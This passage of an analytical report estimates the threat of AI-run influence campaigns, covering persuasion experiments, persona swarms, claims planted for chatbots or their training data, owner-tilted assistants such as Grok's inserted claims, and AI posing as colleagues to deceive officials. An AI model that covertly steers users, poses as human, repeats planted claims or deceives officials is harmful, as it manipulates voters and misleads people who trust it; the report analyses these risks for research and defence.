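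Measuring an effect on votes takes a much larger study. By the same rule, detecting a one-point change in an evenly split vote requires about 80,000 people, randomly assigned to see the campaign or not.

A cheaper method would be to run the campaign in some places and not in others. The Social Design Agency's plan for Ukraine suited this method because it divided the work among 20 regions. Its staff could have picked ten at random, posted comments only there, and compared opinion in the two groups. Twenty regions would have been too few to detect a small effect, but enough to detect the kind of large effect the plan promised. Instead, the planners meant to work in all 20.

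They had a faster source of feedback in Facebook advertising, which they proposed to use to follow users' reactions in real time and to aim further material at whichever groups had "suffered the greatest damage". But an angry comment under an advertisement may come from someone who was already angry, or who is angry at the advertiser. AI would let an operator sort a million such comments by topic and emotion in an afternoon, but the comments would be no better as evidence of persuasion.

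AI also makes the old measures of success cheaper to fake. A person writing ten comments an hour would need 6,000 hours to meet the monthly quota for France and Germany, which is full-time work for nearly 40 people. A model can write the same number for very little money, and other AI accounts can reply to them, so both the output and the engagement in a report may be artificial. An operator could even ask a model to simulate German voters and report how many changed their minds.

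In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents describe a system that monitors social media, profiles individuals and writes propaganda tailored to them. According to the documents, the company had assembled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied having built a bot network or worked on elections. A profile of a politician shows only that someone collected information about her, but a contractor would want a client to take it as a sign of influence. In the largest experiment, tailoring added less than half a scale point to persuasion, so even a working version of the system might achieve much less than its sales material implies.

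Some of the operators OpenAI has caught used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. OpenAI's accounts of them describe no experiments, but that is weak evidence that nobody runs any, because an operator could test with another company's model.

Whether anyone tests a campaign against a comparison group probably depends on who pays. A contractor whose budget depends on reporting success has little reason to run such a test on its own campaign. A client could hire someone else to run one, and a firm that sells to several competing clients might run one to show that its product beats its rivals'. A leaked plan that deliberately left out some regions would suggest that an operator had started to find out what works.

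## Estimating the threat from AI-run campaigns

Testing can tell an operator how far a message moves somebody who reads it. To guess what a whole campaign will do, the operator also needs to know how many people will come across the message, and how much of its effect will survive until they vote. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate:

shift in opinion = share of people reached × effect on each × fraction that lasts until the decision

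Nobody has measured all three for one real campaign, so any worked example is an illustration that fills the gaps with round numbers.

### Two illustrations

If a campaign the size of Doppelganger had 180,000 American readers, and one in twenty switched votes and none switched back, it would move 9,000 votes. That is about 0.006% of the roughly 155 million votes cast in the 2024 presidential election. The readership estimate is generous, because Doppelganger's pages for Americans drew fewer than 180,000 views in ten months, and some of those presumably came from repeat visitors and researchers.

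A small number of votes can still decide an election if they are in the right places. In 2016, about 39,000 switched votes, correctly divided among Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, would have changed the winner. Those states cast about a tenth of the national vote, so if readers were spread evenly, only about 900 of the 9,000 would live there.

For the second illustration, suppose 5% of an electorate each have one open conversation with an AI about a policy. Each conversation moves opinion by 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and a third of the movement lasts until the vote. Average opinion shifts by 0.05 × 10 × 1/3, or about 0.17 points.

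The effect on votes depends on the subject. In the basic income experiment, a conversation that moved opinion by about 12 scale points shifted votes on a hypothetical ballot by 21 percentage points. At that rate, an average shift of 0.17 points in opinion would move the vote by about 0.3 percentage points, enough to reverse a referendum that would have finished 50.2% to 49.8%. In a presidential race, the same kind of conversation moves opinion by only two or three points, so the average shift would be about 0.04 points and few votes would change.

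### Which input matters most

Doubling any one of the three inputs doubles the estimate, so the input that varies most between campaigns matters most. The evidence on persuasion gives a rough range for each input.

| Input | Low value | High value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 0.12%, if every American view of a Doppelganger page came from a different voter | 51%, the extra share of users who heard a hidden argument from a chatbot in eight weeks | More than 400 |
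| Effect on each (standard deviations) | 0.07, for hidden arguments | 0.36, for one open conversation | 5 |
| Fraction that lasts | 15%, five to ten months after a conversation | 100%, if contact comes on the day of the vote | 7 |

Reach matters most by a wide margin, but it makes no difference if the effect on each person is zero, as it may have been for the Internet Research Agency's tweets.

Combining the highest values from every row would give a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations, or about ten percentage points on a little-known ballot question. No known method achieves this, because the methods that reach the most people have the weakest effect on each person. The chatbot that Velez and colleagues built reached half its users only because it kept its arguments short and rare. Open conversations would have to reach about 9% of the same users to match the chatbot's average effect.

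### What a conversation costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how hard it is to get strangers to talk to a persuasive chatbot. They first ran survey experiments with 10,417 people. In one, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. They used those 5 points as the lasting effect and then recruited people in three ways.

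| How they recruited people | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with an offer of $1 for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money | $2.39 | $48 |

The study estimates that persuading someone with ordinary video advertisements costs $100, which is more than its estimate for the chatbot. That comparison assumes that only 1% of a video's effect in a survey would survive in real life, while the chatbot would keep its full effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 academics and campaign professionals, whose median answer was 14%. If the video kept 14% of its effect, persuading someone with an advertisement would cost about $7. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, persuading someone with a conversation would cost between $340 and $530.

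The figures on scale are more reliable. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 typed at least two messages to the chatbot, just under 1%. If 130 million American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, the campaign would get about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Reaching everyone on Prolific in the United States would persuade another 5,500. Models have become more persuasive since then, but a model with three times the effect would still persuade only about 170,000 people through the advertisements, roughly 0.1% of the electorate.

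The experiment also shows how uncertain the fraction that lasts is. Chen and colleagues found that 38% of the effect survived five weeks when they counted people who supported the policy, and 57% when they averaged answers to three related questions.

### When the other side campaigns too

The second illustration assumed that only one side used AI. If a rival campaign has equally persuasive conversations with 4% of the electorate, it moves opinion back by 0.13 points, leaving a net shift of 0.03 points. Well-funded parties already compete in national elections, so a foreign operator adds only a little to one side.

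The estimated threat is therefore highest where a campaign meets no organised opposition. This may happen when one well-funded operator targets a referendum on a technical question, a primary with unknown candidates or a vote in a small country.

Opposing campaigns don't cancel out if an operator wants people to feel doubt. AI conversations weaken people's confidence in their views more readily than they strengthen it, so two rival chatbots could make voters less sure of their views without changing the vote.

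### Outsiders with fake accounts

The estimate can be applied to an outside operator who uses AI to run thousands of fake accounts. The closest precedent is the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign. AI mainly changes production, but it may also increase exposure, because a model can answer everyone who replies.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that human operators in 2016 could post only so often and test only so many versions of a message. The AI "swarm" they fear would consist of personas with lasting identities and memories that vary their tone but pursue a shared aim. It could map who follows whom to find receptive communities, test huge numbers of messages and spread those that drew the best response. Its main method would be to create a false consensus. People judge what is reasonable partly by what those around them seem to think, so a dozen apparently unconnected personas who agree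 might be more persuasive than one good argument.

The historical precedent is least informative on this last point. Someone who scrolled past four of the Russian agency's tweets a day wasn't in a community with its accounts, so the null result for 2016 is weak evidence about the effect of a group of personas that spends a year in a gardening forum.

Such a group would still need to reach people. Suppose that 10,000 personas each have five real conversations a day with different voters for 60 days. They would have three million conversations, reaching about 2% of American voters. If the conversations move those voters by two or three points in a presidential race and two-thirds of the effect fades, average opinion among all voters shifts by less than 0.02 points. And if strangers respond as rarely as the people who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement, the personas would have to approach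 340 million people to get those conversations. Each persona would have to send more than 500 messages a day, which any platform should notice. Personas that had already made friends would get far more replies, but making friends takes time, and few forums are large.

Posing as a human may help a persona start a conversation, but it doesn't seem to make its arguments more persuasive. Chen and colleagues had half their chatbots claim to be human and half admit to being AI, and the two groups were equally persuasive. A swarm that learned from its audience would learn to get likes and replies rather than votes, because it couldn't observe how people voted.

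Fake accounts can do damage without persuading anybody. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of personas could abuse a journalist or candidate until she leaves public life. The KGB's forged Ku Klux Klan letters didn't scare any athletes away from the 1984 Olympics, but a letter is easier to ignore than a year of abuse from people who seem to be neighbours. The three-part estimate doesn't capture this kind of harm.

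### Claims planted for chatbots

An outside operator could also plant a claim where a chatbot will find it. The closest precedent is the 1983 letter in the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, which mainly served as a source for others to cite two years later. With AI, the operator no longer needs a sympathetic editor to place the claim.

But only people who ask about the subject will see the claim. Suppose 1% of voters ask a question that a planted story could answer, a sixth of the answers repeat the story, and reading it moves opinion by 5 points. The average shift across all voters would be 0.01 × 1/6 × 5, or about 0.008 points, even if none of it fades.

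Two arguments could change this figure. Jacob Shapiro, who co-wrote the largest study of chatbots and Kremlin propaganda, pointed out in an October 2025 talk that ChatGPT's underlying models tend to give equivocal answers when they find little evidence, which should make them harder to manipulate. In later tests on invented events, two other models often repeated the false claims, so this protection isn't reliable. The threat could also be greater if, as Schroeder and colleagues expect, planted text enters the data companies use to train their next models. A model could then repeat a claim it had learned even without searching the web, and blocking a list of websites would no longer remove it.

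The number of people reached would also jump if the person asking were a journalist who printed the answer.

### An assistant that its owner tilts

A company that runs a popular assistant already has the audience that outsiders lack. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments. These insertions were too clumsy to go unnoticed, but Velez and colleagues designed their experiment to test a subtler version.

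The nearest precedent for an AI assistant is a television station whose owner decides its slant, such as NTV or the Russian state channels that reached Ukraine. An assistant can reach people more easily, since they have already chosen it and use it for work, but it has fewer chances to show them political messages. Television covers politics every evening whether viewers want it or not, while an assistant mostly depends on users to bring it up. On Velez and colleagues' platform, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, 0.7% the 2026 midterm elections, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion.

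If a third of voters used an AI assistant biased toward one side, and it moved them by about one percentage point, as the hidden campaign on basic income did, the whole vote would move by about 0.3 points. The effect on a presidential race would probably be below 0.1 points, because there are fewer opportunities to persuade voters and opinions of candidates move about a quarter as far.

An owner that argued more openly would probably annoy its customers. Velez and colleagues used a model that predicts users' preferences to score replies to the same opening messages, and the replies written under the subtle instructions scored clearly higher.

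Political slant would also be harder to detect in an AI assistant than it was on television. A rival could record a slanted broadcast and complain about it, but each user of an assistant sees a different conversation. Velez and colleagues suggest regular outside audits that put the same questions to a chatbot over time and look for political changes in its answers. This should work well against a general tilt, but less well if the owner tilted answers only for undecided voters in one state, because the auditors' accounts would have to look like those voters' accounts.

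### Deceiving a few people

A campaign that needs to influence only one minister, two deputies or an editor doesn't have to change average opinion. The Stasi used money in the Brandt vote, so the Tanzanian case is a better precedent for deception. Czechoslovak intelligence invented an American plot against Tanzania, and the country's foreign minister presented the forged documents in public, but President Nyerere checked them with the Americans.

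AI lets a campaign produce more than the letter a Cold War forger could manage. A model can write faultless letters in the target's own language and correspond for months while posing as a researcher or a worried civil servant. It can also study thousands of possible targets before the operator picks one.

Approaching more officials raises the chance of deceiving one, but also the chance that someone reports the operation. Suppose an operator approaches 200 officials and has a 1% chance of deceiving each. The chance of deceiving at least one is 87%. But if each official also has a 5% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the approach, at least one report is almost certain. With ten targets, the chance of a success falls to about 10% and the chance of a report to about 40%. A careful operator therefore has to choose a few targets and prepare well, as the old intelligence services did,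 unless the decision they want to influence will be made before anyone can investigate.

Forgeries from the 1960s are a poor precedent for AI-run deception of officials, because an official then usually had one document to judge and could ask an expert about the paper and the signature. An official who has exchanged letters with a pleasant AI posing as a colleague for six months has already stopped checking. Officials can still telephone the institution where the colleague claims to work, and AI can help their staff check documents. This threat has the least evidence, because none of the persuasion experiments tested officials or editors and a successful deception might stay hidden for decades. It is also the threat where a single success could matter most.

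### How far the researchers disagree

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people have overestimated generative AI's effect on election results. It finds that the large effects many predicted for 2024 didn't appear, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. This is good evidence against predictions that a flood of fakes would wreck elections. It is weaker evidence against small effects, because no survey would have detected a shift of a few tenths of a point, and the models of 2024 were less persuasive than today's.

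In his 2025 talk, Shapiro reached a similar view from the record of covert campaigns. He said that states' attempts to influence other countries' politics through disguised online content peaked in 2018, and that by 2023 only China and Russia were starting new ones. Many governments still use these methods on their own citizens. He also said that Americans have very little direct contact with foreign campaigns, and that Russian operators measure their work in ways that inflate its impact. However, the count includes only discovered campaigns, so it could fall if AI made campaigns harder to detect. Shapiro added that researchers have hardly studied operations in wars, where people may be frightened and short of news. Estimates based on American voters may not apply there.

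Schroeder and colleagues are more alarmed, but they say their forecasts depend on how platforms and governments behave. They accept the evidence that the 2016 tweets had no detectable effect, and two of them, David Rand and Christopher Summerfield, worked on the chatbot experiment with nearly 77,000 people. Both sides know the experiments, and they disagree mostly about whether swarms would reach many more people than human-run accounts did and whether the effects of months of contact would accumulate.

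Joshua Kalla, who worked on both the cost study and the basic income experiment, has focused on reach. In 2025 he and his colleagues concluded that chatbots didn't pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, but said this could change as more people used them. The 2026 experiment supports the first claim, but he and his co-authors noted that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

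The two sides agree most about trust. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon doubts that AI will swing elections soon but worries that it will steadily erode trust in institutions. Schroeder and colleagues fear that people who expect bots everywhere will stop believing real people, and that some operators may even want to be caught. If they are right, public warnings about AI propaganda could add to the distrust those operators want. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would be hard to isolate because trust is falling for many other reasons.

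### Why simulations don't settle it

Some researchers have turned to simulation because they can't run hostile campaigns on real people. For *IO Factory* (2026), Olejnik, Dong and colleagues built an artificial social network in which language models play both the propagandists and the public. Three of the researchers, including Schroeder, also worked on the warning about swarms. In the main runs, 1,000 AI propagandists targeted 10,000 simulated citizens in a ten-stage campaign. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and compared each run with the same population without propagandists.

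The campaigns shifted the citizens' views in the intended direction. On a 0-to-10 scale, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by about 0.13 points relative to the comparison runs, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 points.

A simulated citizen's opinion changes according to a formula. When the citizen encounters a post, a language model scores the post's direction, its persuasiveness and the model's own confidence. The program multiplies the persuasiveness by the confidence, the citizen's trust in the source, a weight for that citizen, a weight that shrinks with repetition, and a rate of change that the researchers set for each topic. If persuasiveness is 0.6, confidence 0.8, trust 0.5, both weights 1 and the rate 0.1, the post moves the citizen's opinion by 0.024 points. A rate of 0.2 would move it twice as far.

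The size of the result therefore depends on numbers that nobody has measured in people. The formula has no term for forgetting, and in the campaign against public institutions, about 90% of the posts the program evaluated changed a citizen's score. In these runs, the same language model, Gemma 4, also wrote the propaganda and judged how persuasive it was.

Reach is the most important input in the estimate, and it is largely a result of how the simulation was designed. There was one propagandist for every ten citizens, and about half the citizens interacted with a propagandist's account. The same ratio among American voters would require more than 15 million fake accounts. An earlier simulation, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), had ten propagandists and 40 ordinary users, and half of those users agreed with the campaign from the start.

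All three main results in *IO Factory* were statistically significant, but this shows only that the program gives similar answers each time it runs. Olejnik and colleagues say their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. They built the system to trace how a campaign moves from a plan to a post to a reader, and to help defenders rehearse. It can be useful for that even if its simulated citizens are unrealistic, since a tool for detecting coordinated accounts mainly needs examples of coordination. Researchers could test whether the program also predicts persuasion by simulating the basic income experiment or the 2016 tweets and comparing the results with the tiny effects found in those studies.

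### What the AI companies have promised

The three leading American developers publish rules about which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them, but those rules differ on persuasion.

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the old rules, the company said it wouldn't release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. It had rated its o1 model as medium for persuasion, mainly because people judged its messages persuasive. Chen and colleagues criticise this method because such judgements seldom match real changes in opinion. In April 2025 the company removed the category. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse.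 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had stopped listing persuasion even as a subject for research.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four serious risks. OpenAI sets three levels of ability for each of the other risks, which are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It sets none for manipulation, calls its approach to that risk exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing a model beforehand.

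Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets a threshold that a model crosses if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and this can reasonably be expected to lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Additional harm means harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for models that cross it, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. To see how close a model is to the threshold, Google DeepMind (2026) runs experiments that compare people who get no AI, people who talk to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, and people who talk to a model without such instructions.

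Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage their developers' work, and one for automated research. The company leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

The estimate gives some support to OpenAI's preference for monitoring, because reach varies far more than persuasiveness, and a test before release can measure only persuasiveness. But monitoring misses operators who use a downloaded model, and it doesn't protect users from a company that tilts its own model's answers. Google DeepMind considers ordinary controls, such as background checks and limits on access, sufficient against misuse by insiders. Anthropic recommends internal controls that would bind even a chief executive, but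 it ties them to the threshold for automated research. Outside audits would protect against tilting by the company better than any of the three policies.

### What would change the estimate

Some findings should raise it:

- An experiment shows that repeated long conversations add up, for example that five of them over two months move people much further than one, and that half the effect lasts until a vote.
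- A platform removes a network of AI personas and finds that thousands of people who disagreed with them had held long conversations with them.
- Requests for advice on how to vote grow from about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude to 1% or more.
- Auditors find that a popular assistant's political answers changed without any announcement.
- An official's or editor's records show that a decision relied on an AI-made document or an invented correspondent.
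- A study in a war zone or a country with little independent news finds much larger effects than American studies do.

Others should lower it:

- A field experiment gives personas persuasion training and months to make friends, and still finds no measurable effect.
- Leaked files from an AI-run operation show that its accounts mostly talked to one another, or that real people rarely replied twice.
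- The effect of a single conversation shrinks as people get used to arguing with chatbots.
- Platforms make it expensive to open and keep an account, for instance by checking that a person is behind it, and the number of active fake accounts falls.
- Audits in many languages find that chatbots correct planted claims even when no reputable outlet has covered the subject.

A rise in the number of AI-written posts, or in reports of foreign campaigns, shouldn't change the estimate much by itself. Posts were already cheap to produce before AI, and the number of reports depends on how hard people are looking.
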